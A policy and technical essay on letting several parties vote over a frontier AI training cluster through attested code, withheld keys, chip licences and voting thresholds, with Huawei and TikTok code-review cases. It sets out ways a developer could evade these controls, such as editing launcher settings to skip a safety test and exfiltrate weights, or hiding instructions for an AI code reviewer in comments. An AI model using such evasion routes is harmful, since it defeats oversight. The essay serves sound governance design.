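Say a group of hospitals has contributed encrypted patient records to the run. When a server starts the new version, 9c3e, and requests the key, the admission service finds that the measurement isn't on the list and sends nothing, so the new version can't read the records.

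This works only if the hospitals have agreed to make the release of their key depend on the auditor's vote. Without that agreement, they could give the developer the key themselves, and they may have no objection to 9c3e, which does their patients no harm. The developer can also train without the records, which might make its model worse at medicine but would not stop the rest of the run.

Withholding the data key would be a stronger check if outsiders owned a large share of the training data and the developer had no plaintext copy of it. That is unlikely for a frontier model, since developers collect much of their data from the public internet. Withholding the key after six weeks also doesn't undo the training on records the model has already processed. A vote over the data key is therefore a reasonable check for a specialised model that depends on one rare dataset, but a weak one for a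 general model.

### Keys to checkpoints made inside the cluster

The developer has no copy of the weights on the first day, because they don't exist yet. If the whole run takes place inside TEEs, the developer never needs one. The admission service creates a key, and the training machines use it to encrypt every checkpoint before saving it, so the developer stores the files but cannot open them.

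A server that restarts with 9c3e would then fail the attestation check and receive no checkpoint key. NVIDIA describes the same mechanism for a company that runs its finished model on someone else's machines, where only a virtual machine that has passed attestation receives the key that decrypts the model. In the governed cluster, a failed check would deny the key to the developer itself.

To use 9c3e anyway, the developer would have to start again from scratch, losing six weeks of work on 10,000 GPUs, or about ten million GPU-hours. If the auditor had refused after one week, the developer would have lost a sixth of that. The members' leverage over the developer is close to zero when the run begins and grows every day, which is a problem if the auditor's most serious objections concern how the run is set up. The second attempt might also go faster, since the developer could reuse what it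 had learned about settings and data.

The developer has easier options if the members have been careless. Approved code might write the weights to a log or a debugging file, so the members would have to check every way 40fa can send data out. The developer might have started from an earlier model that it already held in plaintext. It could also collect the new model's answers to many questions and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights. The copy would usually be somewhat worse than the original but might be good enough.

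The weights would also have to stay locked after training. If the developer receives them when the run ends, as the modeller does in DEPA for Training, the members can no longer block further training of that model by withholding the key. To keep the key from the developer, the model would also have to be served to customers from attested machines, with members voting on the serving software.

A developer would benefit from locking itself out of its model's weights, its most valuable asset, because the same lock would stop a spy or a disgruntled employee from copying them. Of the four secrets, only checkpoint keys would both work with chips now on sale and impose a large loss on a frontier developer that defied the vote. The main technical doubt is how slowly a training run would go across many attested servers.

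### Credentials for the links between machines

A frontier training run needs more than one server, so the members could also withhold the connections between servers. Petrie and Aarne describe how this might work in a design they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The design adds a small, auditable "guarantee processor" to AI hardware, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering.

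1. The developer declares which machines will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor in each machine asks an outside governance system for permission to send data to the machines on its list. The permission can include a limit on time or bandwidth.
3. The governance system returns a signed approval, together with the public keys of the approved recipients.
4. Each processor creates a random key for its own outgoing data, encrypts that key with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
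5. The recipients decrypt the key, check the approval if the rules require it, and can then read the data.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each processor looks up the public keys in a local table, without contacting an outside party. The encryption is equally good, but a vote would have no outside approval to control.

In the auditor's case, the members would make permission depend on the measurement, which is a small addition to the published protocol. Servers running 9c3e would not get permission. Each could still train a small model by itself, but the developer would have 1,250 separate servers instead of one cluster. Losing the cluster would hurt the developer as much on the first day of a run as in the sixth week, even if it had every checkpoint in plaintext.

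A vote to withhold link credentials wouldn't stop current machines from communicating, because the operator can turn confidential mode off and send ordinary traffic over NVLink and the network. Withholding the credentials works only if the hardware has no unprotected route. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to control the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. They suggest building it into a replacement network card, which might be possible without the chip maker's help. The card would control traffic between servers, but each server's own GPUs could still work together because NVLink doesn't pass through the card.

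Each machine uses one key for everything it sends, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one recipient could read all the traffic from the machines that send to it, including what they send elsewhere, but not traffic from other machines. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Asad and Grunseid later measured training slowdowns several times larger on newer chips, so the estimate looks too low as a guide to the time a developer would lose.

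### Licences and signatures for the chips

If chips need outside permission to run, members have leverage even over a developer that has all the code, data and weights it needs. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised them. The manufacturer or regulator could withhold authorisation until auditors had received evidence that the developer had followed the rules.

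A licence of this kind covers the chip, whichever program it runs. In the example, the developer could load 9c3e immediately and run it until the current licence expired. The auditor could then oppose a new licence, but that would halt 40fa and everything else on those chips, including work that nobody objects to. Members might hesitate to stop all of that over one missing test.

Requiring a signature for each job, which is closer to what Sastry and colleagues proposed, would fit the auditor's case much better. The chips would start 40fa but not 9c3e, whether or not confidential mode was on. But researchers at a large developer start new jobs all day, so the number of signatures would be a problem. The members would probably have to exempt small jobs, and the chips would then need a reliable way to detect when a hundred small jobs were parts of one large run.

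The developer could avoid the lock by using chips that lack it, and no chip maker is known to sell AI chips that need this kind of outside approval. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading designs might take one to four years. The older generation would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or until roughly four to eight years after a manufacturer starts. A firmware update could reach existing chips much sooner, but it would rely on the security those chips already have, and an attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes bypass the check that firmware is genuine.

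Firmware also gives the chip manufacturer a say, which the members may not have considered. Chips accept new firmware only with the right signature, usually the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer could sign firmware alone, it could remove the licence requirement at the request of the developer or a government. The flexHEG design addresses this by accepting an update to its rules only when enough stakeholders from a set named in advance have authorised it.

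## Thresholds, deadlines and vetoes

If too few members have to approve a change, the operator may be able to pass it with its own vote and the votes of members it controls, but requiring too many means that a few absent or obstructive members can block changes that everyone else wants.

Suppose there are n votes, and a change needs k of them. The operator controls or influences a votes. Another b votes belong to members who are absent or who refuse everything. The operator must not be able to pass a change alone, so k has to be greater than a. The remaining members must be able to pass a change without the b votes, so k can be at most n − b:

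a < k ≤ n − b

Some whole number k satisfies this only if a + b is less than n.

With seven members, two under the operator's influence and two absent, the threshold k can be 3, 4 or 5. At 3, the operator needs to win over only one other member. At 5, it needs three, which is everyone who is neither absent nor under its influence. Five is therefore the safest choice against the operator, but a third absence would block every change.

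The upper limit assumes that the operator casts its two votes in favour, as it would for new code it wants. Only three votes (n − a − b) are available to withdraw code against the operator's wishes. The constitution could therefore require five votes to add a measurement and three to remove one. If the two missing members were obstructive rather than absent, they still couldn't remove code by themselves. This rule would be easy to program in CCF, where, as Microsoft notes, a constitution can also give members different weights.

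If there are only two parties and one is the operator, k has to be 2 and b has to be 0, so a single absence stops everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require written approval from inspectors before any training run above a certain size, and either side could withhold it.

### Absence and pressure

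Unanimity is costly even when nobody objects. Say each of seven members has a 0.9 chance of answering before the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that all seven answer is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. The chance that at least five answer is

21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 + 0.9⁷ ≈ 97%.

A unanimous rule would miss more than half its deadlines, and a five-of-seven rule about one in forty.

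These figures assume that members' availability is independent, which may not be true of real members. Suppose three of the seven are agencies of one government, and a budget dispute would close all three at once. If there is a 0.9 probability that all three are available and a 0.1 probability that none are, the chance of getting five votes by the deadline falls to 90%.

Shared interests among members weaken the check more when the operator is applying pressure. If the operator controls two votes and the threshold is five, it needs three of the other five members. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each would give in with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If three of them take orders from the same government, and that government gives in with probability 0.1, the chance is 10%. A threshold based only on the number of members,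 regardless of who can give them orders, will therefore offer less protection than it appears to. The constitution could also require that the yes votes come from at least two or three countries.

### Why each replacement machine can't have its own vote

Machines in a large cluster fail too often for people to vote on each replacement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and 47 planned ones. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures in large training runs. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

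Newer clusters are larger and fail more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a lower estimate of one failure every half hour.

In most large runs all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting such a job took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. They redesigned the system so that only the affected group of machines restarts, which raised that share from 44% to 80%. Finding a replacement GPU through Meta's internal cloud could take five minutes, so they also considered keeping spares ready. If a five-minute delay is a problem, a vote among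 several institutions is too slow to use for replacing failed GPUs.

Some failures can be fixed without replacing the machine. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. If the same share held for 80 failures a day, about 60 replacements would remain, and seven members would have to cast about 420 ballots a day. They would soon stop checking what they were approving. Restarted machines could also need votes if the rules identified each machine by a key that its TEE creates at start-up, as CCF does.

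Members could vote on spares in batches instead. Sixty servers with eight GPUs each make up about 0.5% of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so a daily vote on named spares wouldn't leave much hardware idle. A weekly vote would tie up about 3.4%. Voting in batches would preserve some control over individual machines, but members would have to hold frequent routine votes.

Members can instead approve a class of machines by voting once on a description, such as a B200 server with firmware above a certain version running the code with measurement 40fa. The admission service then accepts any machine whose attestation matches the description. This takes seconds and requires no further approval.

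In return, the members give up their say over where each machine is and how many are added. Attestation doesn't show a machine's location, so the operator could put one approved server in a laboratory and try to extract its keys. It could also add thousands of machines to the cluster without a vote. A cap would prevent the expansion but not an attempt to extract keys. For example, the service might admit up to 100 machines a day and refuse more until the members agreed, with a separate limit on the total.

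Members could also restrict admission to a list of known devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the chips could publish its own table of device keys, so that third parties could compare them. Such a list would keep out counterfeit or unregistered machines, but not a genuine machine that the operator had moved.

Members can also approve code by class. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes approval of individual workloads from restrictions that let chips perform only certain functions, such as training on no more than 16 GPUs at once. Broad classes require fewer votes, but they can leave out the detail a member cares about. In the earlier example, the auditor refused version 9c3e because it dropped a nightly test for dangerous capabilities. If the members had approved "language-model training" as a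 class, 9c3e would have qualified. Approval by class is therefore much safer for hardware than for the training program.

### Approvals that expire

The flexHEG proposals of 2025 contain the most detailed published voting rules for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne give an algorithm that each chip's guarantee processor would run when someone offers it new firmware:

1. Compute the hash of the new firmware.
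2. Go through the attached signatures, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the authorised list and any second signature from the same signer.
3. Check each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key.
4. Accept the firmware as soon as k different signers have provided valid signatures.

The algorithm has no way to vote against an update, so a member objects by not signing. Petrie and Aarne would let k, the number of signatures required, vary with the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

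This check controls which updates a chip accepts, but an operator who dislikes a new rule can decline to install the update that contains it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip's periodic licence specify the oldest permitted firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops working once it needs a new licence. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but create more work.

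*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the idea to agreements between states. In its basic configuration, all the approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign a new ruleset. Each ruleset has a limited lifetime, "for example three months", after which the chips lock. If the approvers can't all agree on a new ruleset, a majority can extend the current one.

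The two thresholds make it harder to change the rules than to keep them. If seven approvers each answer on time independently with probability 0.9, all seven are available to sign a new ruleset 48% of the time, and at least four are available to extend the old one 99.7% of the time. Absence alone would often delay new rules but would rarely lock the chips.

Aarne and Petrie point out that if a single approver could extend the current ruleset, it could publicly sign a stricter one, then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Remote attestation would expose the old version, unless the approving state claimed that the chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy, which Aarne and Petrie leave to further research, is to keep each approver's signing key in hardware that numbers everything it signs. Requiring a majority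 makes cheating harder but makes extortion possible. With only three approvers, any two can refuse to extend the ruleset until the third gives them what they want.

In a developer's cluster, the members could put an expiry date on each approved measurement. An auditor who had lost confidence in 40fa could then decline to renew it instead of seeking a vote to withdraw it. If renewal needed four of seven votes, the code would lapse once four members declined. The operator could not save the code by blocking a proposal, because renewal would need yes votes. The drawback is that expiry is slow, since code approved yesterday would still have almost three months left.

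### When the members reach no decision

Suppose the developer proposes 9c3e to seven members under a five-vote rule. By the deadline, four have voted yes, the auditor has voted no and two haven't answered. The constitution has to specify what happens next.

| Rule after the deadline | Result in the example | Who may gain from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The change goes through | 9c3e may run | The developer, by proposing more code than the members can review |
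| Only old code may run | 40fa continues | Anyone who prefers the old code, including a developer that wants to avoid a safety fix |
| The cluster stops | Neither version runs | Any group large enough to block, which can demand concessions |

CCF takes the middle course. Microsoft explains that a proposal stays open until the constitution's rule accepts it, and until then the existing code remains approved. This is a sensible starting point for a training run, because a disagreement over an improvement doesn't destroy work already under way.

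But it works only if machines can still join. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues report, the earlier cluster of 1,250 servers would have about three interruptions a day. If roughly three quarters of these required a replacement server, and a deadlock also prevented votes on machines, the cluster would lose about 200 servers in three months, or 16% of its capacity. Approval by class avoids this loss.

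Treating silence as approval makes sense for minor changes, such as a correction to a log format. The draft treaty mentions a possible presumption of approval for some training runs below its strictest limit. But if the same rule applied to changes to the training program, the developer could submit a large update just before a holiday, when the other parties might not review it in time.

One of Microsoft's sample constitutions requires a majority to pass a proposal but lets any member veto it by voting against it. An absent member can't block a change, as it could under a unanimity rule. But the sample checks the result whenever a vote arrives, so with seven members, four quick yes votes would pass a proposal before a slower member had used its veto. A training cluster would need a minimum review period, perhaps of several days, before votes could take effect.

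The power to stop the cluster gives members the most leverage and is the easiest to abuse. Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that has secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything, wait for everyone else's chips to lock and keep running its own. They suggest a fallback, called a baseline ruleset, that would still let locked chips do small computations, though they expect it to be too hard to build into early versions. A training cluster might have a simpler fallback that lets machines save a checkpoint and run safety tests but not continue training.

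### Urgent security patches

A deadline of several days is a problem when someone discovers a serious flaw in approved code. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches, firmware updates and driver updates among the routine causes of interruption in training clusters. During Meta's Llama 3 run, firmware and operating-system upgrades caused at least one interruption a day. As the account of CCF showed, an operator without a vote can't patch such a flaw alone, but giving it the power to approve code alone would let it evade the rest of the constitution.

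One compromise is to let the operator install an emergency patch that expires after, say, 72 hours unless the members confirm it, but the patch could still leak the model's weights in that time. Once the patched code has passed attestation, it receives the checkpoint key and could copy the weights to an outside address, and the patch's expiry wouldn't bring them back. The same is true of a patch that covers only a driver, if the driver can read the model's data.

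Pausing the run is safer, and the operator can stop its own machines without anyone's permission. Stopping 10,000 GPUs for a day loses only 240,000 GPU-hours, a little over 2% of what they use in six weeks. Members could shorten the wait by keeping a few reviewers on call and accepting a lower threshold for small patches, provided some of the votes had to come from outside members. The pause would be harder to accept if such flaws appeared every week, or if the same machines also served customers.

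If the flaw lets the operator read keys from the TEE, it may not want the patch, and the members need to be able to act against its wishes. Aarne and Petrie describe the same danger among states, where one that had found a flaw could refuse to sign any fix and become the only party free of the rules. Under a five-of-seven rule, an operator with two votes could block the patch whenever one other member was absent. Members should therefore be able to raise the minimum firmware version with three votes, the lower threshold used for removing code. Raising it can only shrink the set of machines that qualify, so a mistake might halt the run but wouldn't release any keys to bad code.

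### Changing the constitution, and writing the first one

Members can get around a high voting threshold if replacing the CCF constitution takes fewer votes. If approving code takes five votes but changing the constitution takes four, then four members can lower the code threshold and approve any code they like. The threshold for amendments should be at least as high as any threshold it protects.

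Adding members needs the same protection. Suppose the operator influences two of seven votes and gets two friendly members admitted. It now influences four of nine. If the threshold is still five, the operator needs one other vote instead of three.

A high amendment threshold also protects bad rules. If amendments need six of seven votes, an operator with two votes can block any reform. A training cluster's constitution could partly solve this by excluding the developer from votes on amendments, much as one of Microsoft's samples leaves the operators' votes out of the count on ordinary proposals. A partner firm that secretly followed the developer's instructions could still vote on its behalf.

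Aarne and Petrie also discuss rules that limit how the ruleset can change, such as a ratchet, under which it can only become more permissive. A ratchet would protect chip owners from abusive new demands, but it would also prevent members from tightening the rules after learning of a new danger. Aarne and Petrie think it might suit a ruleset that began very strict, perhaps after a major incident. More general promises, such as never favouring a particular state, are hard to express in code.

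Somebody has to write the first version of the rules before any of these votes can happen. In CCF, the initial members agree on a constitution and give the file to the operators, who use it to start the network. CCF has no method for reaching that agreement. With flexHEG chips, manufacturers would put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly, so the parties would have to settle who votes before the chips left the factory.

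A developer that joined voluntarily would probably write the first draft of the agreement, or at least refuse one it disliked. It might ask for enough votes to block any change. Under a k-of-n rule, that takes n − k + 1 votes, or three when the rule is five of seven. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a veto too, but think states might accept being outvoted if none could predict which of them would be. A developer has less reason to be unsure whether it would be outvoted, because the arrangement is meant to restrain it. A law that required the vote could deny the developer a veto, but a voluntary contract probably could not.

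### The objection to vetoes

Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto can concentrate power. They also cite cases in which well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve. In a training cluster, a partner firm might use its veto to delay a competitor's model, or a government might demand access to the model in return for its vote.

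A unanimity rule favours different members depending on what they are voting on. Aarne and Petrie observe that if every approver must agree to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the rules. In a governed cluster, where every member must agree before new code can run, that power goes to the most cautious member, or to the one that wants the most in exchange for its vote. Adding members strengthens either effect.

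A threshold below unanimity answers part of the objection, since under a five-of-seven rule no single member can block anything. Three members acting together still can, and they may share an interest. If the default is that approved code may keep running, they can delay an improvement but not halt the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more permissive option for chip licences, in which a signature from any one of several governments is enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects strongly against extortion but does little to restrain a developer with one friendly government.

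Limits on scope help too. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from controls of this kind and write safeguards into law, including protections for whistle-blowers. Aarne and Petrie compare their baseline ruleset to a bill of rights because it would guarantee everyone some computation that no vote could remove. They also suggest that approval could be permanent for certain workloads. That would be risky for a training program in which someone might later find a flaw, but more reasonable for running a finished model that has passed its tests. Ansari notes that researchers have proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several countries, but only as a concept.

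Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the veto as a merit, because one could justify requiring the consent of all major stakeholders if AI development could endanger everyone. This would be more practical if the veto covered chips used for research but not those running services that people already depend on. The argument is strongest for states whose populations would bear the risk. It is much weaker for a partner firm, which may have a commercial reason to refuse, or for an auditor, whose job is to report its findings rather than to decide how much danger the public should accept.

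## What members can learn about code before they approve it

The auditor in the earlier example could not have learned from the measurement that version 9c3e dropped a nightly test for dangerous capabilities. The measurement is a hash, and the hash of a program that leaks the model's weights looks as random as any other.

A measurement also covers only what the machine hashed as the program loaded, which normally excludes training data and the scripts and settings files mentioned earlier. If approved code has a flaw, a specially made data file might take control of the program after it loads, and the machine would still attest to the approved measurement.

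### One launcher, two training runs

The developer might not have needed a new version of the code to drop the test. Suppose the approved code, 40fa, is a launcher that passes attestation, receives the keys, reads a settings file and starts whatever training job the file describes. An administrator could then drop the test by editing three lines of the file and restarting the machines, without changing 40fa.

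| | Run the members expected | Run after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General text and code | Records of successful network break-ins |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Every 24 hours | Never |
| Where copies of the model go | Encrypted storage | Encrypted storage and an outside address |
| Measurement | 40fa | 40fa |

The hardware hashes only the launcher, so the machines attest to the same hash, 40fa, and get their keys in both runs, even though the second run would produce a very different model and send a copy of it out of the building.

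The members can close this gap by approving a launcher that hashes the settings file before using it and adds the hash to its attestation. The admission service would then look for both hashes on its list. However, every new settings file would need a vote, and researchers adjust settings even more often than they edit code. Members could instead approve limits on the settings. The launcher might reject any file that sets the test interval above 24 hours or names an outside address, and let the developer choose everything else. Such limits protect only against changes that someone anticipated.

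Training data is harder to control. A hash identifies a dataset, but nobody can read trillions of words to find out what a model would learn from them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and produces much of its own training data during the run, so members can't hash the complete dataset beforehand. They would have to examine the programs that set the tasks and score the answers instead.

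### From source code to measurement

To cast an informed vote on 9c3e, a member would have to go through four steps:

1. Obtain the source code, the build instructions and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. Compile the program. This is useful only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same program, bit for bit. Many builds are not, for example because the compiler inserts the current time.
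3. Hash the result and compare it with 9c3e. If the two agree, the code the member has read is the code the machines will attest to.
4. Work out what the program would do on the cluster, and decide whether that is acceptable.

Software can do most of the second and third steps once someone has set it up. The fourth takes judgement, and a perfect match in the third doesn't make it easier.

If the developer can't make its build reproducible, the members could compile the code themselves and have the cluster run their copy. Alternatively, an attested machine could compile it and sign a statement that the program came from that source. Neither method helps with components whose source is secret. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of some libraries that most training on its chips uses, so members would have to accept those as compiled files and trust NVIDIA.

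### Huawei's code in British networks

The British government began trying to check Huawei's software in this way in 2010. That year the Chinese telecoms equipment maker opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff there needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work.

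In 2018 the centre had 38 staff, completed 42 evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), a body of officials and industry representatives with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. But the centre's reviewers could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in the networks.

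Huawei had supplied four products for a test of "binary equivalence", in which HCSEC would build each program from source and compare the result with what Huawei shipped. HCSEC had managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that didn't fit the existing networks. Work on the other three was unfinished. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's build process. Build machines still contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers gave different results from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

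The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei satisfactorily matched the source code to the program for eight product builds in 2020. Huawei also promised to do this for every official release of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020, ten years after HCSEC opened. The board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software in 2020. It had warned in 2019 that proving the link between source code and program does not assure quality or security.

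The ten years probably reflect Huawei's poor engineering more than the difficulty of the task. The board said that a modern development process normally provides the link as a side effect. Leading AI developers probably have better build systems than Huawei had, and the members of a training cluster could insist on reproducible builds before the first vote.

The slow pace of review is a more serious problem. HCSEC completed about one evaluation a year per staff member, and the NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. A whole telecoms product takes much longer to examine than a single edit to a training program, but a developer makes many edits every day.

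HCSEC also relied on Huawei to supply what it examined. In 2020 Huawei was late in meeting six of nine hardware requests, although the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that this did not harm the work. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products for review. A training cluster's constitution could guard against both problems. It could let members choose what to examine, and it could start the review period only when they have received the complete source, so that a developer that supplied the source late would delay its own update.

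### Oracle's review of TikTok

The American cloud company Oracle has had a similar role at TikTok. US officials feared that the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, might use its recommendation algorithm to influence Americans. TikTok (2025) described centres where Oracle and independent inspectors could examine the app's full source code. According to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, they also had access to production systems to verify that the deployed code matched what they had reviewed.

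TikTok had far too much code for people to read. In a letter to the company that now runs the US app, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites a Justice Department official's 2024 declaration that TikTok's algorithms contained about two billion lines of code. Oracle had estimated a review would take three years, which works out at about 1.8 million lines a day. A policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that earlier security audits stalled because of the amount of code.

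The same official concluded that source code review "would not and could not" establish that TikTok's features would serve benign commercial ends. The government had a reason to stress the limits of review, because it was in court defending a law that could ban TikTok, but the argument is still good. Code that gives some videos a wider audience might serve an advertiser or a propagandist. Likewise, code that rewards a model for finding software flaws could serve a company that wants to fix them or one that wants to exploit them.

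Markey also worries that ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security patch, which would force the US company to choose between releasing it quickly and reviewing it thoroughly. Unlike a social network, a training cluster could pause during the review.

Oracle's position changed in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over the US app. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture and Oracle took 15%, Fortune (2026) reported. ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the venture. Under the terms published by Silver Lake, another investor, the venture itself continually reviews the source code, "assisted by" Oracle.

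Markey (2026) asked Oracle in a separate letter whether its employees would review any code at all, and complained that the company had refused repeated requests for a briefing. It is also not publicly known whether Oracle builds the app from the reviewed source code, which would be the simplest way to ensure that the app matches that code.

The US government has nevertheless accepted the arrangement. In July 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concluded that a ban on TikTok on federal devices did not apply to the new version. For the facts about the venture's safeguards, it relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel. In August the White House budget director withdrew the instructions that enforced the ban (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The legal question was mainly about ownership, so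 the opinion was not meant to test the code review. Still, it is a discouraging precedent for members of a training cluster, because a government with strong suspicions about an app's code accepted the operator's own account of how it had dealt with those suspicions.

### How much of the code should need a vote

Members could vote on every change to the code, or only on a small fixed layer that starts and records jobs. They could also give up prior approval and rely on a public log of everything that runs.

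Voting on every change gives members the most control but takes a lot of reviewers' time. If, hypothetically, a developer made 300 changes a day and a careful reviewer needed half an hour for each, every member that did its own review would need about 19 full-time reviewers. Reviewing one combined release a week would take fewer votes but little less reading, and researchers would have to wait days to try an idea. This might be tolerable for the last long training run of a new model, once the developer has mostly stopped changing the code, but it would hardly work for the experiments that come before.

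With a fixed layer, the members vote on the launcher and leave the training code to the developer. The launcher could be a few thousand lines long and change only a few times a year. It would hold the keys, record the hash of every program, settings file and dataset before a job started, and block outside connections. It could also run the nightly test, so the developer couldn't remove the test by editing the training code, as happened in 9c3e. The developer could still train the model to do well on that test.

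All of this depends on preventing whoever launches a training run from supplying its code. *AIBoMGen*, the small training platform with pre-approved workflows, lets users supply only a model, a dataset and parameters. Its designers thought that arbitrary code would ruin the platform's guarantees, because it could bypass the checks or falsify the record. The platform hashes the users' inputs and the finished model. In the designers' tests, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and hardly slowed training.

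A researcher on *AIBoMGen* can't run a custom script or a new machine-learning framework until someone has vetted it and added it to the platform. The designers considered monitoring ordinary research tools instead, but decided this could leave some steps unobserved. AICert, an earlier system, uses hardware measurements to tie a model to its settings and data, but it too supports only fine-tuning inside one predefined software container. Frontier researchers constantly write new training code, so a fixed layer would be useful to them only if it could run unreviewed code in isolation. *AIBoMGen*'s designers hope that TEEs will eventually allow this for a wider range of code. Isolation will be harder on a large cluster, where training code needs fast access to the chips and the network, than on a platform that handles small tables and images.

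A public log requires the least from everyone. The developer signs a statement containing the new code's measurement and submits it to the log, which returns a receipt. The admission service gives keys only to machines whose code has a receipt. Nobody can refuse the new code, but the developer can't run it secretly on the governed cluster.

Microsoft's Signing Transparency service, built on CCF, is a working example of such a log for ordinary software. IOActive tested the service between April and June 2025 and confirmed that it must record its own code upgrades in the ledger before running them. Customers can look up the history of Microsoft's deployments. IOActive examined nine security claims, as far as it could without a live production service, and judged the system robust.

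The one flaw with a security impact that IOActive found was a typing error in CCF's function for verifying attestation reports from AMD processors. The error kept CCF from fully validating the attestation data. IOActive rated it only a medium risk, and Microsoft fixed it. But a voting cluster built on CCF would have relied on the same function to keep unapproved machines out, so members need to review the voting software as well as the developer's code.

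IOActive did not assess the hardware or the procedure for starting the service, in which someone supplies the initial secrets, users and code. It warned that a service started with compromised hardware and code could let malicious changes through later. It recommended making the start-up procedure repeatable, so that others can verify the result.

A log entry for a training cluster would probably contain only a hash of the code, since the developer would want to keep the source secret. The auditor would see that code with hash 9c3e had replaced code with hash 40fa on a certain day, but not that the new version had removed a test. The entry becomes more useful if the auditor has the right to demand the source afterwards, because a cleaned-up version would have a different hash. The auditor may still discover the change too late to stop a leak of the weights.

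A frontier developer would probably need to combine these approaches. Members could vote on the launcher and on limits for the most sensitive settings, and the launcher could log everything else for later inspection. The developer would then need approval a few times a month instead of hundreds of times a day, but members might learn of a harmful change to the training code only after it had run.

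### Reviewing code that AI writes

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers, and a team of AI agents can rewrite a large part of a program overnight. This makes human review of every change even less realistic than the TikTok case suggests. It is also less safe to assume that someone at the company understands each change and could explain it to an auditor.

AI can also review the code. Oracle's estimate of three years dates from 2024 or earlier, and today's models could read two billion lines much faster than Oracle's staff. The models are also good at finding security flaws. A member could write a CCF-style ballot that approves a minor change only if a chosen AI reviewer has signed a favourable report. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the few changes the AI found suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest.

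Members would have to be careful about which AI they used to review the code. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and the developer under review is likely to be one of them. Its own model might miss problems in code that the model itself had written, or be biased in favor of its maker's code. A competitor's model would avoid both risks, but the developer would object to sending its code to a competitor.

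A developer with access to the reviewing model can also test many versions of a harmful change on its own copy until one passes, and only then propose that version to the members. It might also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code's comments. Using several models from different companies, with questions the developer has not seen, would make this testing harder. A dishonest developer could still try again each time a member refused, so repeated proposals that narrowly fail should prompt a human review.

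Even a flawless reading of the code leaves much of the fourth step undone, because the members care mostly about what the trained model will be able to do. Neither a person nor an AI can reliably work that out from the training program. Members could ask the developer to try a proposed change on a small model first and let them test that model. These tests should catch crude problems, such as a missing safety test or a reward for deception, but some dangerous abilities may appear only in the full-sized model.

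### Review without giving away the code

A developer's training code contains methods that competitors would pay a great deal for, and each additional reader might leak them. The risk is greatest if a voting partner firm also develops AI.

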